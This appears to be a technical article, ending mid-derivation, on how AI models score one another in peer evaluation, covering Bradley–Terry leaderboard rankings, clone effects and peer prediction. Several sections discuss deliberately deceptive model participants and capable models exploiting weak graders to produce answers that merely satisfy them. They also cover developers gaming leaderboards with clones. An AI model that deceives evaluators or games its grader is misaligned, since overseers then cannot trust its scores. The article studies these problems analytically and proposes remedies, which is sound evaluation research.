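# How one model changes the scores of the others when AI models are evaluated against each other

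## How models are scored against one another, and three ways one can change another's score

In peer evaluation, evaluators score AI models using other AI models instead of an answer key. They compare a model's answers with those of the other models, measure how much its answers help predict theirs, or have the models grade one another. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models take part, and it can rise or fall even if the model itself doesn't change.

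In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) ran evaluations of this kind on four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The copies had the same weights, but some were instructed to answer honestly and others deceptively. Suppose three copies are honest and one is deceptive, and the evaluator replaces one honest copy with a second deceptive one. The two remaining honest copies give exactly the same answers as before, but their scores can still drop. Under peer prediction, the method used here, a model earns its score by helping a separate model guess what the others answered, and one of those others now answers differently.

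The models under evaluation are the *participants*, and all the participants in one evaluation form its *pool*. The pool's *composition* is how many participants are honest and how many deceptive, which families they come from (a family is one developer's line of related models, such as Llama or Claude), and how capable they are. In the example, the pool keeps its size and only its composition changes. Composition can change without anyone building a new model. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) has models rate one another's values, and it counts a language model together with a persona prompt as one participant. Five language models with five personas each therefore make a pool of twenty-five, and rewriting a prompt is enough to change the pool.

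A *deceptive participant* is a model that someone has prompted or trained to give convincing false answers. In the formal setup of Qiu and colleagues, each participant has an answer that only it knows. It is honest if it reports that answer, and deceptive if it uses some rule to turn the answer into a different one and reports the result. An honest model can therefore be wrong, and on hard questions it often will be.

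A *clone* is an identical or nearly identical copy of a model that enters the pool as a separate participant. Qiu and colleagues call all their copies of Llama clones, though a copy instructed to deceive answers quite differently from the other copies. Clones in the strict sense also behave alike, so they add the same strengths and weaknesses to the pool more than once.

### Scores with and without an answer key

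GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, has 448 questions in its main version, each with one correct option. A model that answers 300 correctly scores 300 out of 448, regardless of how many other models take the test or how they answer.

A model's score can still depend on the other models in the pool when the results are combined. Stanford's HELM project, which publishes leaderboards of language models across many tests, used to rank models by mean win rate, which is roughly how often a model outscored the others on the list, averaged over the tests. Adding five weak models to such a list raises the win rates of the models above them, even though no model's answers have changed. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025) replaced the win rate with a plain average of test scores, both because the win rate was "dependent on the set of models being compared" and because tiny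 differences in the underlying scores could reverse the rankings.

A model can grade its competitors without making their scores relative. In WildBench, a dialogue test in the same HELM leaderboard, three language models mark each conversation against a checklist. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, is also on the leaderboard. But the same three models grade every participant, even when others join or leave, so the marks don't depend on who else is in the pool. Changing the graders could change the marks, and Xu and colleagues averaged across three because a grader may favour models that resemble it.

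Qiu and colleagues argue that for the hardest tasks given to the strongest models, there are often no reliable labels and no stronger model to act as judge. Weak supervision is a poor substitute, because a capable model can learn to exploit its gaps and produce answers that merely satisfy the grader. Peer prediction is meant for tasks that lack reliable supervision, and the model that does the predicting may be far weaker than the participants.

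Models are also made to score one another for a more mundane reason, which is to reduce the bias of a single judge. *PRD* (Li, Patel and Du, 2023) evaluates answers to open questions, such as requests for an email or a long explanation, where many different replies can be good. Human comparisons of such answers are slow and expensive, so researchers usually used the strongest available model as the only judge. Single judges had known biases, including a preference for whichever answer came first and for their own answers. *PRD* borrows from peer review among students and has every model review, so that the others dilute any one model's bias, but the verdict then depends on which other models take part.

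Some traits could not have an answer key even in principle. Chang and colleagues ask how kind a model is, or how well it fits conservative values, and observe that reasonable judges may disagree about the right label for a given reply. They instead compute a consensus of the participating models. Each score is defined for a stated population of models, set of criteria and set of scenarios, and all three appear in its notation.

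Qiu and colleagues argue that a score that holds only within one pool is still useful to developers, who mostly want to know whether a new version of a model improves on its predecessor. That seems right, as long as the other participants do not affect which version ranks higher. The second use they give is the safety check before release, where an evaluator decides whether a model meets a fixed standard. This is less convincing, because beating model B shows that a model meets the standard only if B is already known to meet it. They add that many relative comparisons could be combined into something like the Elo ratings used in chess. That would place more models on a common scale, but a chess rating also depends on which opponents a player has faced.

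### Opponent, reference and judge

The most familiar way one model affects another's score is as its *opponent*. On Arena, the public site that began as Chatbot Arena, a person types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators then use the record of wins and losses to estimate each model's strength, known as its Bradley–Terry score. Beating a strong opponent is better evidence of strength than beating a weak one, so a model's score depends on how strong its opponents appear to be, which depends in turn on their own opponents. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) stress in *Leaderboard Hacking*, a study of rankings built this way, that results between two models can therefore shift the standing of a third that took no part in them.

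Arena's operators also decide which models can be opponents. Under the listing rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard includes only developers' own foundation models that are generally available to the public. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that this pool keeps changing, with new models added every few days and occasional withdrawals.

People cast the votes in Arena, so it is not peer evaluation in the full sense. No model judges another, and nobody scores a model's answers by how well they match or predict another model's. This makes Arena convenient for studying the opponent's role in isolation. If the operators remove a third model from the record and the order of two others changes, with the remaining votes unchanged, the third model can have affected that order only as an opponent.

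The same holds for some tests in which models do the judging. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs one called AA-Briefcase, in which models complete long office projects and produce the files a client would expect. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, part of the score comes from pairwise comparisons of the submitted work, and one judge from a panel of three models decides each comparison. The panel does not change when a new participant arrives. As long as it stays the same, participants affect one another only as opponents, much as they do on Arena.

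A *reference* is a participant whose answers serve as the standard for scoring another participant. In peer prediction, the *source* is the participant being scored, the *target* is another participant, and the *expert* is a model that estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's answer. The more the source's answer improves the expert's prediction, the higher the source's score. Participants take turns as source and target, so replacing one gives each of the others a new target to help predict. The source and target do not compete, and the target can change the source's score just by answering differently, even if it is no better or worse than the source.

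The expert is not part of the pool, but changing the expert also changes the scores, and Qiu and colleagues state that scores from different evaluators are not comparable. Isolating the pool's effect on scores therefore requires keeping the same expert.

Like peer prediction, *The One-Word Census* (2026), a survey of 105 language models, uses references. It scores each model by how surprising its short answers are among those of all the models surveyed. A model that always gives the same unusual word will look less unusual once enough newly added models give it too.

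Finally, a model can act as a *judge*, marking or comparing other models' answers. In the scheme of Li and colleagues, GPT-4, Bard and Claude might each answer a question and then each review the answers in pairs. If Bard is removed, the others lose an opponent and every answer loses a reviewer. Li and colleagues, like Chang and colleagues, give more weight to the judgments of models that score well themselves, so removing a model can also change how much weight the remaining judges carry.

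The table shows in which capacities participants can affect one another under each system.

| System | What decides the score | Opponent | Reference | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA accuracy | An answer key | No | No | No |
| Arena | Human votes on pairs of answers | Yes | No | No |
| Pairwise part of AA-Briefcase | A fixed panel of three models | Yes | No | No |
| *The One-Word Census* | The spread of answers across the field | No | Yes | No |
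| Peer prediction, as Qiu and colleagues use it | An expert's predictions of other participants' answers | No | Yes | No |
| Peer ranking, as Li and colleagues and Chang and colleagues use it | Comparisons by the participants themselves | Yes | No | Yes |

### Number, order and honesty

"The score changed" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how much they matter.

In the mildest case, only the number changes. If a new model joins and every older model loses exactly 30 points, the older models keep the same order and the same gaps between them, so the shift is harmless for ranking. Ratings fitted to wins and losses are especially prone to such shifts because they have no natural zero. Someone has to fix the scale, and Artificial Analysis does this for AA-Briefcase by setting GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. Changing that anchor would shift every rating. When the company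 re-anchored the scales of two of its tests in September 2026, it said the benefit was that ratings would be more stable as new models arrived (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

A uniform shift can still mislead anyone who reads a score by itself, such as a buyer with a minimum score in mind or a journalist comparing this month's score with last year's. One response is to stop updating scores. For its overall index, Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when the model joins. The published rating then doesn't change, but two models that joined months apart were rated against different pools, and the ratings don't show how this affects the comparison between them.

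A change in the *order* of two models is more serious. It requires an uneven shift, in which the lower-scoring model gains on the other by more than the gap between them. Voting theorists call the property that rules this out *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that whether A ranks above B should not depend on whether C is also a candidate. If a ranking lacks this property, a developer who asks whether version two is better than version one may get a different answer depending on which competitors are on the list.

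An unchanged order is weaker evidence of a sound leaderboard than it seems. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines what happens to a leaderboard of six models when different people do the annotating. It changes the annotators rather than the models, but the same point applies when the models change. Win rates can shift unevenly without changing the order if no two models are close enough to swap. Shifts of the same size could well reorder a longer list with smaller gaps.

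The scores may also stop distinguishing honest models from deceptive ones. This is separate from whether the ranking is correct in general, because two honest models of similar ability may trade places without any deceptive model gaining, and a deceptive model may rise above all the honest ones while they stay in order of ability among themselves. The second case is much worse for an evaluator who turned to peer scores because nobody could check the answers, since the published ranking would not reveal the problem. Researchers can detect it only if they know which participants are deceptive, which in practice means that they planted them.

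A judge may believe a persuasive falsehood whichever other models are in the pool, so not every failure to catch a deceptive model is an effect of the pool. The pool is the cause when the same answers, with the same judge or expert, distinguish honest models from deceptive ones in one pool but not in another.

*The One-Word Census* notes that a model's score on its measure can change because the model changed or because the models it is compared with did. Operators can also change scores. When Arena began counting votes from a new kind of session in May 2026, it warned that some scores would shift slightly. Differences in scores and ranks between two snapshots of a live leaderboard mix all of these causes. To isolate the effect of the pool, one has to keep the answers, votes and method the same, change only the list of participants, and recompute the scores.

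## Theory of pairwise rankings: how a third model changes the order of two others

The Bradley–Terry scores on Arena and similar leaderboards are based on a 1952 idea from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It assumes that each competitor has a single strength, and that the difference between two competitors' strengths determines how often one beats the other. When an operator fits these strengths to votes, a third model can change the order of two others even if the votes between those two stay the same.

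### From wins to scores

Write θ for a model's strength. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the chance that model A beats model B as

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

If A and B are equally strong, A has a 50% chance of beating B. That chance rises to 73% if A's strength is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. No third model appears in the formula, so the true chance that A beats B cannot depend on which other models are in the pool. Other models can affect the estimated chance, because the strengths have to be estimated from votes.

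The standard method for estimating the strengths is maximum likelihood. For any proposed set of strengths, the formula gives each recorded vote a probability, and the analyst chooses the set that makes all the votes together most probable. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) expresses this as minimizing a sum of penalties. The penalty for each vote is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome, so an upset adds more to the sum than an expected win. If A and B are the only models and A has won 52 of 100 matches, the best fit is the difference in strength that predicts a 52% win rate for A, which is ln(52/48), or about 0.08.

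The formula contains only differences between strengths, so the scale has no natural zero, and analysts set one in different ways. Oyarhoseini and colleagues set one model's strength to zero. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, make all the strengths sum to zero. Under the second convention, adding a model can change every reported strength without changing the differences between the existing models, because the sum now includes the new model's strength.

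Leaderboards usually print these strengths on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. *Style Over Substance* (2023), a study of biases in the evaluation of language models, gives the chess version of the formula, in which R stands for a player's rating:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The Elo scale uses the same curve in different units. One unit of θ equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so A's lead of 0.08 is about 14 points. A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of matches, and one with a 400-point lead wins 91%.

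In chess, a player's Elo rating changes after every game by a fixed number (32 in *Style Over Substance*) times the difference between the actual and the expected result. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games, so *Style Over Substance* repeated its calculation 10,000 times with the games shuffled. Fleisig and colleagues point out that Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry formula to all votes at once, treats the models as unchanging, and takes only the range of numbers from Elo. The order of the votes doesn't affect this fit, so it can't explain why scores change after a new model joins.

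### Why the order follows total wins

Suppose that every pair of models plays the same number of matches, s. At the best fit, each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If the strengths predicted too few wins for A, raising A's strength would make the record more probable, so those strengths could not have been the best ones. The same holds in reverse if they predicted too many. For each model A, then,

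$$\text{wins of } A = s\sum_{X \neq A} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_X)}}$$

where X runs over all the other models. A stronger model has more predicted wins against the same field, so the model with more actual wins must get the higher score. One can read off the order by counting wins, without fitting anything. Hays and colleagues prove this and warn that it may fail when some pairs meet more often than others. On a leaderboard with an uneven schedule, a model could collect wins simply by playing more often or by meeting weak opponents, and the fit corrects for that.

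In a ranking by number of wins, a win over C counts as much as a win over B. If A and B are close, their results against C can therefore determine which of them ranks higher.

### Three models and a reversal

A has won 52 of its 100 matches against B and leads by 14 points. C then joins and plays 100 matches against each of them. A beats C 60 times and B beats C 75 times.

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
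|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52 | 60 | 112 |
| B | 48 | – | 75 | 123 |
| C | 40 | 25 | – | 65 |

Refitting the scores puts B about 27 points ahead of A, with C 114 points below A. The results between A and B haven't changed. B ranks higher because it won 15 more matches against C than A did, which outweighs A's 4-win lead over B in their direct matches.

How far the gap moves depends on how much C plays. At these win rates, B overtakes A once C has played each of them 27 times. C affects the gap only because its matches against both models compare them indirectly. If C had played only A, the gap would not have changed, because the strengths could then match A's records against B and C exactly. A second model with C's record would increase B's lead to about 48 points. With more and more such models, the lead would approach 120 points, and the direct matches between A and B would hardly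 affect it.

The 120 points come from the matches against C alone. B beats C by odds of 3 to 1, and A beats C by odds of 1.5 to 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, dividing the first odds by the second gives the odds that B beats A. B should therefore beat A by 2 to 1, and A should win about 33 of their 100 matches, but A won 52. No set of three strengths can reproduce all three results. In the fitted results, A beats B 46 times, A beats C 66 times and B beats C 69 times, each about six matches off the actual result.

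If the formula were true, 100 matches per pair would produce a mismatch at least this large by chance about once in thirty tries. If the win rates were the same over 1,000 matches per pair, chance would no longer be a serious explanation, and we would have to conclude that the formula is wrong for these models.

If the formula were right and the matches unlimited, C could not reverse the order. A beats B 52% of the time, so A would be stronger than B, and a stronger model does better against every opponent. If B beats C 75 times in 100, A would beat C 76 or 77 times. A's total would then be 128 or 129 wins against B's 123, and A would stay ahead however many models were added. A reversal can therefore happen only if the formula is wrong for the data or there is too little data.

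### The Borda count

Voting theory helps explain C's effect in the example. Under the Borda count, each voter ranks all the candidates, and with three candidates the first gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted Bradley–Terry order is the same as the Borda order if there are unlimited votes and the pairs are chosen uniformly at random. They define a candidate's Borda count as its average chance of winning against the others, which produces the same ranking as the points. Their proof adds a small penalty on extreme scores, because a model that has never lost would otherwise get an infinite score.

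The three-model record could have come from 100 voters with perfectly consistent opinions. They might divide as follows.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | A | B | C |
| 33 | B | A | C |
| 15 | B | C | A |
| 25 | C | A | B |

Of these voters, 52 rank A above B, 60 rank A above C, and 75 rank B above C, the same counts as in the matches. A gets 212 Borda points, B gets 223 and C gets 165, which is each one's earlier win total plus 100. If A and B were the only candidates, A would win by 152 points to 148.

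The 15 voters in the third row change the order. They prefer B to A whether or not C is a candidate, but when C is included they rank it between the two, which puts B two points ahead of A on their ballots instead of one. No voter ranks A first, C second and B third, so A gets no similar gain. The Borda count lacks independence of irrelevant alternatives, and a Bradley–Terry ranking inherits this. Fleisig and colleagues describe how someone could exploit it by entering extra models that usually lose to A and beat B, a tactic they call strategic nomination.

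The same reversal can happen with tasks in place of voters. If a benchmark ranks the models on each of 100 tasks and combines the ranks, and the tasks divide as the voters did, adding C again reverses the order of A and B. Fleisig and colleagues cite Zhang and Hardt (2024), who use voting theory to show that irrelevant models can change the combined ranking when a benchmark with many tasks uses only the order of the models on each task. HELM's old mean win rate had the same weakness.

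With three or more models, a ranking cannot always prevent a third model from affecting the order of two others by using only their direct matches. A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A, in which case no ranking agrees with all the direct results.

### Voters and prompts of different kinds

The record in the table of voters contradicts the Bradley–Terry formula only because it pools groups that want different things, not because any voter was careless or undecided. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for something that affects the votes but is missing from the data, such as who the voter is, which of several criteria the voter applied, or even the day of the week. On a leaderboard, the type of prompt can also be hidden context. If B is better than A at code but worse at letters, and C is good only at letters, a single strength for each model can't describe all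 three.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) show that this is enough for a clone to change which item ranks first. They study training on human preferences, where annotators compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a reward function to their choices. They note that the ranked items, usually answers, could also be the models that wrote them.

Their example has three options and three groups of annotators. The largest group, 40% of the population, prefers a to b and b to c. The other two groups are 30% each; one prefers c to a and a to b, and the other prefers b to c and c to a. Within each group the Bradley–Terry formula holds exactly, and a person's favourite beats their second choice by 10 to 1 and their last choice by 100 to 1. In the population as a whole, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. These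 results form a circle, so no ranking can agree with all of them.

Procaccia and colleagues score each option by adding up its win rates, counting one half for the option against itself. This gives 1.59 for a, 1.50 for b and 1.41 for c. When they add an exact copy of c, the totals become 2.04 for a, 2.14 for b and 1.91 for each copy of c, so b overtakes a. People's preferences among the three options haven't changed, but a has gained an opponent it beats 45% of the time, while b has gained one it beats 64% of the time.

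Collecting more votes would not help, because the example already assumes that the data show the population's true win rates. Confidence intervals on a leaderboard do not reveal the problem either. They measure the uncertainty in a score that comes from having too few votes in a given pool of models, so with more votes they would become very narrow around both the old order and the new one.

A better fitting method can't recover the population's average opinion either. Procaccia and colleagues construct two populations, each with two groups of equal size, in which option a beats option b exactly one third of the time. The average strengths of the two options are close in one population and can be arbitrarily far apart in the other. Because the votes are identical, any method must give the same answer for both populations and be badly wrong about at least one. For a leaderboard, this means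 that the votes may not determine which model is better on average, a problem separate from the effect of which models take part.

Procaccia and colleagues ran one small case study in which OpenAI's language model GPT-4o mini both wrote descriptions of Paris and stood in for annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard fit gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, it gave descriptions about art the highest. They say the study shows a case where clones matter, but not how often they do.

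### Too few votes

Even when voters are all alike and the formula is exactly right, adding a model can change the order of two others by chance, because the results of its matches are partly luck. Suppose A's true chance of beating B is 52%, and A won 52 of their 100 matches. If each then plays 100 matches against C, A should win about 1.5 more than B does. But the difference between their win totals against C typically strays from its expected value by about six wins, which is more than A's lead of four over B. In about one case in six, adding C puts B ahead. With 10,000 matches per pair at the same rates, this would almost never happen.

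Hays and colleagues study what a developer can gain from this luck by entering copies of its own model. Earlier results, including that of Procaccia and colleagues, depended on there being different kinds of voters. Hays and colleagues instead assume that every voter follows the same Bradley–Terry formula and that every pair of models gets s votes. The developer wants one of its models to come first on some list it cares about, such as all models, cheap models or open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download).

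Entering an extra copy of a model gives its developer another chance to rank first, because each copy collects its own votes and its score depends partly on luck. Hays and colleagues call this the "lottery ticket" effect. If ten developers each enter one model and all ten models are equally good, each has a 10% chance of coming first. A developer that enters two copies raises its chance to 2 in 11, or 18%, and one that enters ten copies raises it to 10 in 19, or 53%. This happens even if no rival's score changes. With unlimited votes, every copy would get the same score and the advantage would disappear.

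The copy is also a new competitor. Every other model now has matches against it, and these affect the scores when the ranking is fitted. This new-competitor effect may help or hurt the developer, depending on how those matches turn out. Hays and colleagues say that it changes any existing model's chance of coming first by at most a constant divided by √s, where s is the number of votes per pair. Four times as many votes per pair would halve this limit.

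The lemma they prove is weaker. Its bound has an additional term that shrinks only as the number of models, m, grows, and the coefficient of 1/√s increases roughly as m^(3/4), where s is the number of votes per pair. For 300 models with 30 votes per pair, m^(3/4)/√s is about 13, which must still be multiplied by a constant whose size the proof leaves open. A bound on a change in probability is informative only if it is below 1. The lemma therefore settles what happens with very large numbers of votes, but is little help with lists such as Arena's coding and expert rankings, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair when Hays and colleagues examined them. Their simulations, in which some models gained seven or more places from a single clone, are better evidence for such lists.

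Their main theorem combines the two effects. Given enough models and enough votes per pair, a developer gains by entering one more copy of any model that is still in contention. A model is in contention if it has some minimum chance of coming first and there is also some minimum chance that none of the developer's models does. Although the extra chance comes from having few votes, the theorem requires many so that the new-competitor effect is small. The race must still be open with that many votes, so the theorem is about models that are very close in strength. Copying a model that has no chance of winning doesn't help, because the copy has no chance either.

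### Rankings that resist copies

Hays and colleagues call their own remedy You-Rank-We-Rank. It adjusts the scores after the fit, without changing the votes or the fit itself. Each developer must submit a ranking of its own models. The operator then replaces each model's score with the lowest score among that model and the models its developer ranked above it.

Suppose a developer enters two copies of one model and, before they are scored, ranks the first copy higher. If the fit gives them 1400 and 1420, the second copy drops to 1400. If the fit gives them 1420 and 1400, nothing changes. In both cases the developer's best score is the first copy's score, the same as if it had entered that copy alone. A related proposal for academic peer review averages the two scores when they disagree with the ranking. That would leave the developer with 1410 in the first case, so it would keep part of the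 benefit of entering a second copy.

Hays and colleagues prove that with enough votes and enough models, a developer can gain at most a negligible amount by doing anything other than entering each of its models once. This holds whatever rankings the developers submit. If the rankings are also correct, the largest error in any model's score cannot increase. The operator does not need to know which models are copies, which helps because a developer could disguise a copy by changing it slightly.

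The guarantee depends on the same assumptions as the rest of the analysis: like-minded voters, a correct formula, equal numbers of votes per pair, strengths that are not too far apart, and all models entering at once. The last assumption matters most on a live leaderboard, because a developer could enter copies one after another, watch how each performs, and place every new copy above its predecessors until one scores well by chance.

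Developers may also have reasons to submit a false ranking. A developer whose closed model is slightly better than its open-weight one may hope to come first among open-weight models. If it ranks the closed model higher, and that model scores low by chance, the open-weight model's score can fall too. Hays and colleagues offer a version that corrects scores separately within each list, so that developers do best by ranking honestly even when there are few votes. But two models may then appear in opposite orders on different lists. In another version, for developers who don't know which of their models is better, the operator applies a developer's ranking only where the confidence intervals of the scores overlap.

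You-Rank-We-Rank removes a developer's reason to enter copies, but a third model can still reorder two others. The method still starts with the ordinary fit, and its correction changes nothing if A, B and C come from three different developers, so B still overtakes A.

Procaccia and colleagues handle copies within the fit itself by weighting each item by the share of all possible items that lie closer to it than to any other item in the data. An item with no near neighbours gets a large weight, and two near-copies split one between them. In their illustration, three items at corners of a square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last item lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24 and gives the two near-copies a combined 0.42, only slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone. They prove that this weighting keeps the change in the fitted scores below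 any chosen limit, however small, if the copy is close enough. The proof assumes that the data reflect the true win rates and that annotators give similar items similar values.

However, the method needs a measure of distance. Procaccia and colleagues compare answers using numerical representations of the text. Whole models have no obvious equivalent, so a leaderboard's operator would have to decide how similar two models are before ranking them. The operator could compare how often their answers agree, but a developer might then make a copy look different by altering its style.

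*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows that Elo-based ratings are sensitive to redundancy in the data and can reinforce its biases, intentional or not. Instead of using the usual fit, the paper treats evaluation as a three-player game and derives ratings from the game's solution, which is designed so that redundant entries have no effect. This goes further than correcting for developers' copies, because users can also submit similar prompts repeatedly on a site open to anyone.

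Ignoring copies is a weaker property than independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the worked example, a method that discounts only duplicates would not discount C, because C is a different model with its own record.

### Can Elo ratings make relative scores absolute?

In the three-model example, the Elo-style ratings that Qiu and colleagues propose as a source of absolute scores depend on which models are in the pool. If B's rating is fixed at 1000, A's rating is 1014 when only A and B are in the pool and 973 after C joins, even though A, B and their direct matches haven't changed. Fixing one model's rating anchors the scale but doesn't keep the gaps between models constant.

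The common scale is still useful, and it covers even models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of opponents connects them. The gaps on that scale would be the same in every pool if the Bradley–Terry formula held and there were plenty of data. Evaluators can check the formula on any three models by predicting the result of one pair from the results of the other two pairs, then comparing the prediction with the actual result. In the example, the prediction was 33 wins for A, but A won 52. If the predictions are far off for many trios, a model's rating depends as much on the pool as on the model itself.

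Peer prediction adds a second way for a third model, C, to change the ranking of A and B. If evaluators score A and B in a pool of two, C can affect their ranking only through the later fit. If they score all three together, C's answers also influence the scores that determine whether A or B wins.

An evaluator who needs a fixed standard can rate each new model separately against a frozen set of reference models, with the same number of matches against each. New models then cannot affect one another's ratings, and results can be compared from year to year. The ratings still measure strength only against those reference models, so a different set could reverse the order of two candidates.

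## Theory of peer prediction: why an honest model's score depends on the other answers

Peer prediction began as a way to pay people for honest opinions that nobody can check, such as restaurant reviews. Two people who ate at the same restaurant tend to notice similar things, so one person's honest review helps to predict the other's. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a payment rule that Miller and colleagues published in 2005. Under this rule, the payer uses one person's report to forecast a second person's, then pays the first person according to how accurate the forecast was. Someone who expects everyone else to be honest earns the most by being honest too.

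To make the forecast, the payer had to know beforehand how people's opinions are related, which is rarely possible. People could also earn more by coordinating than by answering honestly. If everyone gives every restaurant five stars, each report predicts the others perfectly. *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023) cites an online experiment in which participants coordinated on the best-paid report. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) describe uninformative equilibria of this kind as a long-standing concern in the field.

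Lu and colleagues solve the forecasting problem with a language model, which can estimate how probable one text is given another. Qiu and colleagues do the same and adapt a payment rule from Schoenebeck and Yu that gives no reward for uninformative agreement.

### How the score works

Schoenebeck and Yu imagine three friends, Alice, Bob and Chloe, who watch a political debate and then say who won. Alice, the expert, forecasts Bob's opinion, hears Chloe's, and revises her forecast. Alice earns money for the accuracy of both forecasts, and Chloe earns more the more accurate the second one is. Bob earns nothing, but he and Chloe are assigned their roles at random, so he also has a reason to be honest.

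In the version for language models, where participants take Chloe's role as source and Bob's as target, the score of source *s* is

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\Big[\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr\nolimits_j(A_t)\Big]$$

where A_s and A_t are the answers of the source and the target, and Pr_j is the probability that expert *j* gives. The sum runs over all targets and all experts. A positive term means that the source's answer made the target's answer look more likely.

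An invented example, not from either paper, shows the size of these numbers. Suppose the answer to a question is yes or no with equal probability. Each honest model is right 80% of the time, and the models make their mistakes independently. Two honest models are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree 68% of the time. An expert that uses these probabilities first gives the target's answer a probability of 50%. After seeing the source's answer, it gives 68% to the same answer and 32% to the opposite one. The source scores ln(0.68/0.50), or 0.307, if the target agrees and −0.446 if it disagrees. Its average score is 0.066 per pairing.

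Qiu and colleagues give the expert a prompt with three earlier questions and the answers of both models, called Alice and Bob, followed by a fourth question with only Alice's answer. The software makes the expert write out Bob's actual answer word for word and records the probability the expert assigns to it. It then repeats this with a prompt that leaves Alice out, and Alice's score is the difference between the two log-probabilities. Answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so most of the score comes from the reasoning rather than the final answer.

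A score based on whole texts can reflect things other than honesty. Lu and colleagues warn that a language model may reward superficial similarity, such as two reviewers writing in the same style, so they have a model rephrase and summarize each report before scoring it. In one version they also measure only what a report adds to a synopsis of the item under review, so repeating a paper's abstract does not raise the score.

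Qiu and colleagues made one change to Schoenebeck and Yu's payment rule. The original rule subtracts three times the score of the first forecast from the source's payment, so the three friends' total earnings equal twice the improvement in the forecast. Qiu and colleagues subtract that score only once, which gives up the guarantee about total earnings but makes the evaluation score more stable. The source can't influence the first forecast, so its incentives stay the same. The trade-off makes sense for long answers, whose log-probabilities can run to hundreds. Under the original rule, a source's score would mostly reflect how hard its targets were to predict.

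The paper is also inconsistent about whether to pair each participant with itself as well as with the others. The first algorithm does, while the second algorithm and the proofs do not. This matters because an expert that has seen three examples in which Alice and Bob gave identical answers will expect a fourth, so the source earns roughly −log Pr(A_s), which is large when its answer is unusual. If honest models answer "no" 5% of the time, a model that always answers "no" would earn 3.0 from being paired with itself, against an average of 0.2 for an honest model. If the models' answers are only weakly related, this bonus can exceed everything an honest model earns from the other pairings. The calculations below leave the self-pairing out.

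### Theorem 1: honesty as an equilibrium

The first theorem of Qiu and colleagues extends a result of Schoenebeck and Yu from three agents to any number. It assumes that all participants and experts share a *prior*, meaning that they assign the same probability to every combination of private answers. This prior covers, for example, how often two models give the same answer and which mistakes they tend to share.

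Under this assumption, everyone being honest is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no participant or expert can raise its own expected payoff by changing its behaviour while all the others stay honest. By the same theorem, no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected payoff.

The proof starts with the experts, each of which is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the target's actual answer. This is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, which means that an expert maximizes its expected score only by reporting the probabilities it believes. An expert that believes there is a 68% chance of agreement has an expected score of −0.63 if it reports 68%. If it reports 90% instead, its expected score falls to −0.81, because the small gain when the answers agree doesn't make up for the much lower score when they disagree.

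The proof then turns to the source. Its answer affects only the second forecast, so a lie can change nothing else in its score. Write A* for a participant's private answer and σ for the rule that turns it into a lie. Against honest targets and experts, the expected cost of lying is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(A_t^*\mid A_s^*)}{P(A_t^*\mid \sigma(A_s^*))}\right]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid A_s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid \sigma(A_s^*))\big)\Big]\ \ge\ 0$$

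The right-hand side contains the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is never negative and measures how much a forecaster loses on average by using the wrong probabilities instead of the right ones. When the source lies, the expert forecasts from an answer that the source did not have, and this lowers the source's score. In the yes/no example, a lone model that reports the opposite of its answer sees its score fall by 0.271 per pairing, from 0.066 to −0.205.

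This is a *counterfactual comparison* between a model's score and the score the same model would have had if it alone had answered differently. A ranking compares an honest model with a deceptive one in the same pool, and the theorem doesn't cover that comparison.

A source also loses nothing by lying if its false answer leads the expert to the same forecast as its true one. Schoenebeck and Yu, and Lu and colleagues, exclude this case by assuming that different answers lead to different forecasts, a condition called *stochastic relevance*. The condition fails when the participants' answers are unrelated, and then honest and dishonest models both score zero.

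The last part of the proof compares honesty with other equilibria. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score against one target is the *mutual information* between their answers:

$$I(A_s^*;A_t^*)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

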